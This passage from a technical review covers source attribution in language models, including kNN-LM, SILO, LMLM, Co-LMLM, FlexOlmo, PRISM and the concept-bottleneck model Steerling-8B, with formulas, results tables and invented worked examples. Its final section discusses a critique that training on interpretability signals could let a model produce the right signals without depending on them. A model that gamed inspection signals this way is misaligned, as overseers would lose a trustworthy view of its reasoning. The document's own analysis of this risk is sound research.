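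Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, most likely because their format required less text than Fan's. Fan's format made the model restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify every step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. Truncation doesn't explain all of the losses, though, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a larger token allowance. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models can produce output that is valid in form but wrong in content.

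None of these experiments used a citation format. Bracketed step numbers are much less demanding to write than Fan's JSON, but a format that lists premises and sub-questions, like FARD's, is closer to the JSON in difficulty. FARD's student models still did better than those trained on plain reasoning, so training a model on a format may remove the drop in performance caused by requesting the format in a prompt.

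In both studies, letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss. But citations added afterwards may not show which sources the model used, because the pass that adds them has only the finished text and searches for a plausible source for each step.

### Which tasks suit each style

Calculations and other chains of deduction benefit most from links between steps, because each step has few premises and a checker can use the links to find errors. When a problem is hard for the model, it is safer to let the model reason freely and add the links afterwards. Writing the links during the reasoning makes more sense when the model has been trained to do it or the problem is well within its ability.

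When a model answers questions by finding facts in supplied material, adding citations in a separate pass after ordinary reasoning gives broader coverage than citing while answering, and it can't change the answer. Citing while answering is better for fact-checking, where a few correct citations matter more than many doubtful ones. It is also better for work that combines observations over several steps, at least with models as capable as Gemini 3, because steps that rest on evidence are hard to distinguish from inferences afterwards.

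Citations add little to short answers that nobody will check, and plain chain-of-thought is quicker. Neither cited reasoning nor plain chain-of-thought is a reliable guide to why a model gave an answer. To find out, an investigator would have to change the suspected cause and run the model again.

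## Architectures that keep sources in a separate store or module

When a model writes its own citations, nothing in the network ensures that the citation and the fact come from the same place. Some researchers have therefore built models that get part of their information from labelled entries in a store or from separate modules of the network. The software can record which entry or module the model used, so the model doesn't have to name the source itself.

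Keeping sources in a separate store or module differs from pasting search results into the prompt of an unchanged model, the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG doesn't attribute anything by itself, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, so developers have to add a way of citing the retrieved documents. An unchanged model may also answer from its weights instead of the prompt, so *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell the two cases apart. A separate store can make such classifiers unnecessary if the weights don't contain the stored facts, or if the model calculates the store's contribution separately from its own.

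### Predicting the next word from stored examples

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, calculates the two contributions separately. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built it from a finished model without further training. They ran the model once over a collection of text and stored an entry for every word. The entry's key is a list of numbers that the model computes from the preceding words, and its value is the word that came next. To predict a word, the model computes a key for the current text and finds the stored keys closest to it. If dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, the neighbours' prediction for a word y is

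p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours whose value is y) / (sum of exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours)

The final prediction mixes this with the model's ordinary prediction, p_LM:

p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

Suppose the store contains the invented article about the Norrby tide mill, and the text so far is "The mill's new wheel is made of". On its own, the model gives "oak" a probability of 0.30 and "larch" 0.10. With λ = 0.25 and three neighbours, the calculation is:

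| Source | Next word | Distance | Share of p_kNN | Adds to "larch" | Adds to "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Norrby Tide Mill Reopens* | larch | 1 | 0.665 | 0.166 | – |
| *Choosing Timber for Sea Walls* | larch | 2 | 0.245 | 0.061 | – |
| A guide to old water mills | oak | 3 | 0.090 | – | 0.023 |
| The model's weights | – | – | – | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Total | | | | 0.302 | 0.248 |

The store changes the most likely word from "oak" to "larch". The article about the mill contributes 55% of the probability of "larch", the one about sea walls 20%, and the weights 25%. With only the other two entries in the store, "larch" would have a probability of 0.26 and "oak" 0.29, so the mill article caused the choice. Anyone with the store can work this out from the formula, without retraining the model.

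These shares are exact, but each covers a single word. The weights also compute the keys, so they determine which entries count as close. Because the store in the main experiment held the model's own training data, the part of a prediction that came from the weights could reflect the same articles. Khandelwal and colleagues stored only the next word with each key, so a developer who wanted citations would have to add a document identifier.

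The store lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12. It could also replace some training, since a model trained on 100 million tokens with a store of about 3 billion reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. The best λ, the weight given to the store's predictions, was 0.25 for text like the training data and 0.65 for a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books, so a large part of each prediction still came from the model's weights.

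The main drawback is the size of the store, which needs an entry for every token. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes, but 3 billion keys still take up over 180 gigabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for the model. Scoring 250,000 tokens, with a search for each, took around 25 minutes, or 6 milliseconds per token.

### Keeping legally risky text out of the weights

A store is better for tracing if the model never trained on the store's contents. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain text and material under permissive software licences. They kept text that might be copyrighted or private in a separate store, which the model consults only when it is in use. The table gives perplexity on three kinds of text that the training data barely covered. Pythia, included for comparison, is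 a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text.

| Test text | SILO, weights only | Passage pasted into the prompt | kNN store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The store closed about 91% of the average gap to Pythia, while pasting the closest passage into the prompt closed 27%. A pasted passage helps only as far as the model can use unfamiliar text, whereas the store changes the model's output probabilities directly. The test favoured the store, though, because each kind of text had its own store of similar text, and Pythia also improved when given a store.

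Min and colleagues tested removing the seven Harry Potter novels from the store. For each novel, they measured perplexity with the other six in the store, then with none of them. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the weights alone. A deleted entry can't contribute to any later prediction, but the weights could still contain a passage quoted in permissively licensed training text.

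One of the attribution examples for SILO shows that a causal source may not be a supporting source. In the sixth Harry Potter novel, a minister hears of a mass breakout from the wizards' prison, Azkaban. SILO predicted the word "Azkaban" partly from a passage in the fourth novel, where a character recalls being sent there without a trial. That passage doesn't describe a breakout, so it would not support the sentence if cited.

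Searching the store made SILO considerably slower than the plain model, and larger stores slowed it further. The store also doesn't settle the legal question, because the model can still copy protected text and crediting an author isn't the same as having permission.

Text with a separate citation for every word would also be hard to read. NEST, the system in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024), copies spans from a store so that consecutive words share a source. On factual questions and biographies, it took 33.2% to 95.5% of its tokens from the store, in spans averaging 3.0 to 27.9 tokens, depending on the model and settings. A 28-token span can contain a complete claim, but a three-token span may be just a name, in which case the claim about the named person or thing comes from the model's weights.

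### Replacing memorised facts with lookups

Most words in a sentence don't state a specific fact, so searching for every word is wasteful. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models that look up specific facts in a database and take everything else from their weights. They later renamed these "limited memory" language models, keeping the abbreviation LMLM.

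Zhao and colleagues first marked the facts in the training text, a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. GPT-4o marked 1,000 documents, and the cleaned annotations were used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to mark the rest. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The database holds 54.6 million facts.

The marked text contains a lookup just before each fact. After "Napoleon was born on" comes a query with his name and "birth date", then the value that the database returns, and then the article's own words, "August 15, 1769". The date therefore appears twice. Training uses the ordinary next-word loss but skips the returned values:

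L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), over every token t outside a returned value

The model learns to write the query because the query counts towards the loss. The returned date counts only the second time it appears, when the model can copy it from a few tokens back, so training does little to make the model memorise it.

When the finished model writes a query, the software pauses it, finds the database entry closest in meaning and inserts its value. If no entry is similar enough, the software inserts "unknown" or lets the model continue without a lookup, depending on the task. Schreieder and colleagues found that only 4% of approaches that use outside evidence fetch it while the model is writing.

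Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. FactScore is the share of facts in generated biographies that a reference source supports, and T-REx asks a model to complete short factual statements. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Same size, trained as an LMLM | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The LMLM with its database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
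| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With the database, a small model scored nearly as well as one about 18 times its size. But the testers forced a lookup for every T-REx statement and made lookups more likely in the biographies. The scores therefore show how much the database helps when the model uses it, but are weaker evidence of whether the model uses it when it should.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text, measured without the queries and returned values, fell by an average of 1.98 points across four models, even though the models wrote their own queries and sometimes retrieved the wrong value. It also fell when Zhao and colleagues included the queries, which supports their argument that learning to look up a fact is easier than memorising it.

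The score with the database switched off is the best test of what the weights still contain. Without its database, the LMLM completed fewer T-REx statements than a model with ordinary training, so it had memorised less, but it still completed 38.5% of them. Some of those answers may be guesses, such as a French birthplace for someone with a French name, and others may be facts the model memorised because the marking missed them. If an LMLM states a fact without a lookup, the fact can't be traced to a database entry.

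### Deleting a fact

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. The task is to make a model forget 5% of this material, so that it behaves as if it had never seen it. They deleted the relevant database entries without changing the weights. In a statistical test, the result was indistinguishable from a model trained without those facts, and scores on other material didn't fall. Negative preference optimization, which retrains the weights to forget, damaged the model's other abilities.

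A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that none exists. But in a separate check, the loss on the returned values stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised them. Another limitation is that the authors described in TOFU are invented, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained everything about them. A real person's birthplace might appear in many documents, and deleting the database entry wouldn't remove what the weights had learned from unmarked mentions.

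An LMLM's trace consists of the query and the entry it returned. A reader can check both and notice, for example, if the model looked up Napoleon's date of death and presented it as his date of birth. The weights still determine when the model looks something up, what it looks up and how it words the sentence around the value. Every query adds tokens to the output, and developers have to mark all the training text before training.

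### Entries tied to documents

An LMLM entry doesn't name the article it came from, and it can hold only facts that fit the three-part form. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a store of short stretches of text, each copied word for word from its source document and linked to it. To look something up, the model produces a marker, and its internal state at that marker serves as the search key in place of a written query.

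A second training loss teaches the model to produce useful keys. Another language model writes a question for each marked fact, and training brings the state at the lookup marker closer to the state produced by that question than to the states produced by other questions. The total is

L = L_next-word + 0.25 × L_matching

where the next-word loss again skips the marked facts. This design makes the returned text traceable to a document, but it gives up the readable query of the earlier LMLM.

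The largest experiment trained 360-million-parameter models on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, with Wikipedia added near the end. The store for the following tests held 240 million entries from Wikipedia. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, PopQA here covers little-known subjects, and SimpleQA contains deliberately difficult questions with short answers. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

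| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary training, with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

The store did better than RAG on PopQA and SimpleQA, and worse on TriviaQA and T-REx. On SimpleQA, this very small model scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. Combining the two methods gave the best scores on all four benchmarks, but it puts retrieved passages back into the prompt, which makes an answer's origin uncertain again.

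With its store switched off, Co-LMLM answered half as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the ordinary model, which is the clearest sign that facts have moved out of the weights. The two models scored almost the same on PopQA, most likely because a model this small stores few facts about obscure subjects anyway. In biographies, Co-LMLM without its store had a higher FactScore than the ordinary model (16.2% against 11.9%), so its weights clearly still held some facts.

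Feldman and colleagues also examined 100 PopQA answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 cases the model retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it never looked up what the question asked for, and in one it retrieved the right text but didn't use it. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved and named Bob Woodward, but the answer key referred to a different book with the same title. A link to the source document would let a reader discover the mix-up. Only one error came from failing to use the right text, which suggests that the model usually copies what it retrieves, though the analysis didn't check whether correct answers depended on the retrieved text.

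Perplexity on simplified Wikipedia articles fell from 14.0 to 10.5 for models of this size trained on Wikipedia alone. That figure assumes the model starts each lookup in the right place. Co-LMLM still had lower perplexity under a stricter calculation, which penalises the model when it is unlikely to start a lookup in the right place. Scores on general language tests hardly changed for the model trained on web pages (55.0% with ordinary training and 55.1% for Co-LMLM). Deletion on TOFU again worked without retraining.

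The model took 2.2 milliseconds to produce a search key, while a version that wrote out its question took 28.6 milliseconds. Neither time includes the search itself. A larger store that included web pages had 2.2 billion entries. At 96 bytes each, the keys alone take up about 210 gigabytes, while the model needs less than one. The keys also depend on the model's weights, so further training could make the store out of date. Feldman and colleagues do not solve this problem.

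Most of these LMLMs learned lookups from the start of pretraining, but for the deletion test, Zhao and colleagues taught an existing Llama model to do lookups. *KARLA* (2026) trains a model to answer from an existing database, using training examples generated from that database. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) adds trained memory modules to existing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measures how much each kind of memory improves accuracy. These measurements don't identify which document an answer came from.

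*Search From the Start* (2026) is a borderline case. It trains a model to search during pretraining. The sources stay outside the model, as in ordinary search, but the model learns to depend on them much earlier. It outperformed a model trained with the same amount of computing, and still did so after both were trained further in search.

### Modules trained on separate owners' data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's weights by data owner. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which part of each layer consists of parallel networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, but in *FlexOlmo* each expert was trained separately so that data owners could contribute without sharing their data.

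Every owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. The owner adds a copy of its expert networks, trains the copy on private data and keeps everything else frozen. Because all the new experts learn to work alongside the same public one, Shi and colleagues can later combine them without joint training. For an input x, the layer's output is

y = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(x), over the experts with the highest router scores

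where Mᵢ is expert i and wᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The router compares x with one list of numbers per expert. Each list starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner then adjusts it in training.

The full version of FlexOlmo had a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The seven datasets stood in for private data. The full version averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. That was higher than the 46.3 scored by an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together with the same amount of computation, but lower than the 51.5 the ordinary model scored with twice as much.

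Removing an expert withdraws its owner's data without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Removal covers only the data the owner contributed, so a news story copied to a public web page would remain in the public expert. An optional step that adjusts the whole router on public text chosen to resemble the private data could also leave a slight trace of a removed owner's data in the router.

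Shi and colleagues used the router to combine experts and to leave one out, and they plotted which experts it selected for each kind of text. Maths text tended to activate the maths expert, the public expert was often active whatever the subject, and the mixture varied between layers. This shows that routing depends partly on subject. They did not test the routing weights as evidence of an output's origin, and a high weight may mean only that the text resembles an owner's data, as with the provider watermarks of Lu and colleagues.

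A high weight also doesn't guarantee that an expert affected the answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed experts from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose experts were trained together. Removing the seven highest-weighted of a layer's eight active experts raised perplexity by less than 9% on average in the early and middle layers tested, but by 54% in the last layer. FlexOlmo's experts may behave differently because they were trained on separate data, but the result is a good reason not to treat routing weights as measures of how much each expert influenced the answer.

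Even an expert that determines an answer could be using public knowledge, because it began as a copy of the public expert. A developer could test for this by replacing an owner's expert with the public expert and generating the answer again. If the answer changed, training on the owner's data had made a difference. The test could identify only an owner's whole dataset, not a document in it. It would also leave the attention layers that all the experts share unchanged.

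The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces memory use by replacing some full-size experts with much smaller adjustments to the public model.

Sharing an expert is not completely private either. Given the openings of 10,000 maths documents, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the continuations almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that the router's list of numbers reveals the average of an owner's private documents, and its own method adds public text to hide that average. The objection applies best to the list's starting values, because FlexOlmo's owners later adjust them.

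### Predictions built from groups of training examples

A model can also keep its sources separate in its final calculation. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which expresses each prediction as a sum of learned patterns called prototypes. Some of the researchers work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a model that routes predictions through named concepts rather than prototypes.

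An ordinary transformer ends with an internal state z, which an output matrix W turns into a score for every possible next token. PRISM finds the few prototypes pᵢ most similar to z, gives each a weight aᵢ, and keeps the remainder as a residual r:

Wz = Σ aᵢWpᵢ + Wr

An inspector can see how much each prototype added to the score for "larch" and how much the residual r added. The sum is exact for any set of prototypes, however, because r is whatever they leave over. Two additional losses link the prototypes to training data by pulling each prototype towards the model's internal states for real training text, and those states towards the prototypes. A prototype therefore leads to a group of similar passages rather than to one document. The layers that compute z are the same as in an ordinary model.

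Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy was at most 2.5 points below that of matching ordinary models. Estimating the influence of training examples through the prototypes was about 500 times faster than comparable methods for ordinary models with the same memory. An operator can also turn down a prototype to suppress an unwanted behaviour without retraining, although the residual may still carry part of the pattern.

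## An architecture that routes predictions through named concepts

PRISM's prototypes have no names, so an inspector has to read the passages behind one to work out what it stands for. The developers of a concept bottleneck model choose the names first. They draw up a list of concepts that people understand, then build the network so that it makes its predictions from those concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification. A model that identifies birds, for example, could score a photograph x for concepts c such as "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", then predict the species y from those scores alone:

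x → c → y

Training needs labels for both the concepts and the species, with a loss for each. If the second step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much "hooked beak" added to the score for "eagle". The user can also correct a wrong concept score and see whether the answer changes.

A list of features may be enough to identify birds, but no list covers everything a language model writes about. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to generative models by adding unlabelled concepts, which represent whatever the labelled ones miss. Guide Labs scaled this version up for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was built and tested.

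A concept such as "coastal engineering" may indicate what kind of knowledge went into an answer about a mill wheel, but not which document the answer came from. Steerling-8B has a separate search over its training data for finding the source.

### A model that fills in blanks

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. In training, the software replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model predicts the hidden ones. The text is divided into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model predicts each token using only the tokens in its own block and earlier blocks. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and repeatedly fills in the position where it is most confident until the block is complete.

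Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because a concept such as "ranked-choice voting" usually spans several words, and a block lets the concept influence a whole phrase. The mask token also gives the model a learned way to represent a missing word, which helps trace an output to the prompt. The concept layer works without diffusion, and they also tested it on ordinary next-word models.

### Splitting the internal state into concepts

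At each position, the network computes an internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Before turning h into scores for the possible tokens, Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

h = Σ aᵢKᵢ + Σ bⱼUⱼ + r

Each Kᵢ is the vector of a known, named concept, and each Uⱼ is the vector of an unknown concept that the model learns on its own. The activations aᵢ and bⱼ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly each concept is present. The residual r is the part the concepts don't account for. There are 33,732 known concepts and about three times as many unknown ones, but the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known and the 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position.

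Suppose the model is filling in the wood of the Norrby mill's new wheel. In this invented example, the state has two numbers instead of 4,096. The output weights are (1, 2) for "larch" and (2, 0.5) for "oak":

| Part of the state | Activation × vector | Adds to "larch" | Adds to "oak" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Timber | 0.9 × (1.0, 0.4) = (0.90, 0.36) | 1.62 | 1.98 | −0.36 |
| Known: Coastal engineering | 0.5 × (0.2, 1.2) = (0.10, 0.60) | 1.30 | 0.50 | +0.80 |
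| Unknown concept 17 | 0.8 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.80, 0.40) | 1.60 | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| Residual | (0.20, 0.14) | 0.48 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Total | (2.00, 1.50) | 5.00 | 4.75 | +0.25 |

Coastal engineering adds 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.30 to the score for "larch". The shares add up exactly to the score because the output layer only multiplies and adds, so applying it to each part of the state and summing gives the same result as applying it to the whole state. In the network's earlier layers, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no such split exists.

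The difference column is more useful than the score for "larch" alone. Coastal engineering adds less to that score than Timber does, but it is the reason "larch" wins. Without its contribution, "oak" would lead by 4.25 to 3.70.

As in PRISM, the residual makes the sum exact whatever the vectors are, so exact shares don't show that the concepts are the right ones. With the residual included, the output layer of the finished model receives exactly the h it would have received without a concept layer, although Guide Labs' earlier post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* described the direct path from h to the output as removed. The concepts can therefore influence how the model works only through training.

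### The added losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_words + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

The word loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions of masked tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with labels, which apply to chunks of text of around 150 tokens (256 for maths and code) and don't mark where in the chunk a concept occurs. The model's probability that concept c occurs somewhere in a chunk is

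P(c in chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − a_c,t), over the masked tokens t

If three masked tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for Timber, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. The loss pushes this number up if the chunk has the label and down if it doesn't. When the chunk has the label, one strong activation is enough to make the loss small.

The reconstruction loss L_rec trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss L_indep penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts to keep them from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

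These losses leave room for concept leakage, in which a concept's activation carries more information than its name suggests. An activation for "sports" might also encode a person's gender if that helped predict the next pronoun. To limit this, the software often replaces the model's activations with the true labels during training, so that extra information in the activations is useless. It does this every time at the start and about half the time for most of pretraining, then phases it out because the model won't have labels when it is in use.

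### Where the concept names come from

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million chunks of text. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded the incoherent ones, had the same Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They added about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related content. They then trained a smaller model to assign the labels and used it to label about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

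The labels are usable but noisy. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), the Mistral model rated the concepts derived from its own tags 3.50 on average. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B trained on, averaged 2.94 on new text. Using the same model to generate and rate labels could inflate the scores, but human raters gave slightly higher scores on small samples.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts after seeing only the words most typical of each. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and incoherent words in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72. The Atlas names therefore fit the text they came from,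 but the study didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that the trained model uses a concept as its name suggests.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and to concepts

To trace an output to the prompt, a user wants to know how much a token's score would change if a word in the prompt were missing. Steerling-8B estimates this with integrated gradients, an established method that moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up the effect on the score. If xᵢ is the vector of a prompt token and m is the vector of the mask token, the token's share is

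(xᵢ − m) · (average gradient of the output score between m and xᵢ)

For ordinary models, researchers often use a list of zeros as the blank, although those models never encountered such a list in training. The mask is a better choice because Steerling-8B has learned to treat it as missing information. Steerling-8B was trained on whole masks and whole words, never a blend of the two, so only the two ends of the path from mask to word are familiar to it, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar.

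The software traces a chunk of output to concepts by adding up each concept's shares, as in the "larch" example, over all the chunk's tokens and ranking the totals. This tracing uses the model's own calculation directly, so nothing has to be estimated.

### Finding similar training text

The training-data search compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. While the labelling model processed the training data, it also produced a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion chunks. Guide Labs compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64 and grouped similar lists together, so each search covers only a few groups. The index still takes up 808 gigabytes.

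After Steerling-8B writes a text, the software divides it into chunks, runs each chunk through the model again and averages the model's internal states. The average is a list of 4,096 numbers. It can't be compared directly with the entries in the index, which a different model produced, so a small network with about 15 million parameters converts it to the index's format. The search then returns the training chunks whose entries are closest to the converted average, along with their source documents.

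Madsen and colleagues report one test of the index. They searched for 1,000 chunks already in it, and the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression did little harm. The test doesn't evaluate the translation network or whether the results for newly written text are useful as sources.

The authors say that this kind of tracing finds similar text and doesn't show influence. They define it as finding the training text that the model itself represents as most similar to its output. Their system only partly meets that definition, because it makes the comparison in the labelling model's format. They trained the translation network to reproduce the numbers that the labelling model would give the same chunk. If it did this perfectly, the results would be identical to those of an ordinary search using the text alone, and Steerling-8B's internal state would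 add nothing.

Guide Labs made stronger claims when it launched the model. Its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), promised to trace any token to its training data and said that this data had driven the output. The accompanying demonstration showed how the concepts in a passage were distributed across datasets such as Wikipedia, which is much less specific than naming a document. A month later, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) referred to training documents that had "shaped" the model's answers. Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), an essay that the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, claimed "full training data traceability". By June, Guide Labs was more careful. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which announced the technical report, promised only to find the training data that an output resembles.

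The company's own examples show why the distinction matters. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the passages in the March post include one stating that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th. That passage is similar in form and subject, but it doesn't support the claim about Obama, and the model is unlikely to have learned the claim from it. For a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the results include the opening of a blog post about changing culture through language.

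The search can still be useful because a near-identical result suggests that the model may have copied a text, and a list of similar passages gives an investigator somewhere to start before testing for causes. But a result doesn't count as a supporting or causal source until someone has checked it.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Since the list of concepts stays the same size, that share falls as models grow. It was 89% in the smallest test model, whose main network had about 10 million parameters, and would be below 1% in the largest current models.

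To measure the layer's effect on ability, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without it. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed offset in how performance scales with computing power, not a growing penalty. But their fitted curves aren't quite parallel. In diffusion models, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.053 without the layer and C^−0.072 with it, where C is the amount of computation. The gap therefore narrowed as computation increased, probably because the long concept list had impaired the smallest models.

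There is less evidence for larger models. The paper describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the compute budgets it lists for these test models differ by a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its final loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models.

At full size, the comparison is with other organisations' models, on the average of seven benchmarks:

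| Model | Training computation, compared with Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. The gap varies widely by model. Steerling-8B beats two models from 2023 but is 10 points behind LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the computation.

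Factors other than the concepts contributed to that gap. Late in pretraining, the software masked too much of the text, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little maths or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired some of this damage. How much of the gap the concept layer itself causes remains uncertain without a comparison model of the same size, trained on the same data but with no concept layer.

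The August 2026 version of the report adds a model tuned to follow instructions. This model is further behind, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks compared with 45.4 for five similar models.

### Whether the concepts govern the output

The main outside criticism comes from simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong. In a post titled *Steerling-8B*, part of *simulus shortform*, simulus objects that training activations to match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The concern is that the model may learn to produce the right signals without changing how it works. Steerling-8B could then look interpretable even if its named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

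Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that an explanation has to meet to be faithful, and these help to separate the parts of the objection:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Concepts take part in computing the output | Their shares are terms in the output score |
| Agreement | Shares predict the effect of changing a concept | Exact at the output layer if all else stays fixed |
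| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such changes | Missing in pretraining, added later |
| Interpretation | The name describes what the concept carries | Favoured words match the name at about 3.8 out of 5 |
| Coverage | Concepts account for most of the prediction | About 88%, known and unknown together |

The simplest form of the objection is wrong, because a known concept's share is part of the score, and deleting it changes the score by exactly that amount. But this is arithmetic, and it would hold even if the concept were badly named. It is harder to establish whether the concept called Timber carries information about timber, and whether the model depends on it.

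Steering provides some evidence. To steer the model towards a concept, the software adds the concept's vector to the internal state in several layers while the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2:

| Model and method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
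| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After a short run of further training, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| The same run with steering practice, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Final base model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding a concept's vector makes the model write about that concept, which suggests the names are not arbitrary. However, the resulting text is worse than what the model writes when the prompt asks for the topic. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors.

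Guide Labs responded by training the model directly on steering, rewarding it for activating the added concept and using words typical of it. The same objection applies, because the model practised the skill that the test measures. But the short run without practice had already raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21, so practice explains little of that improvement.

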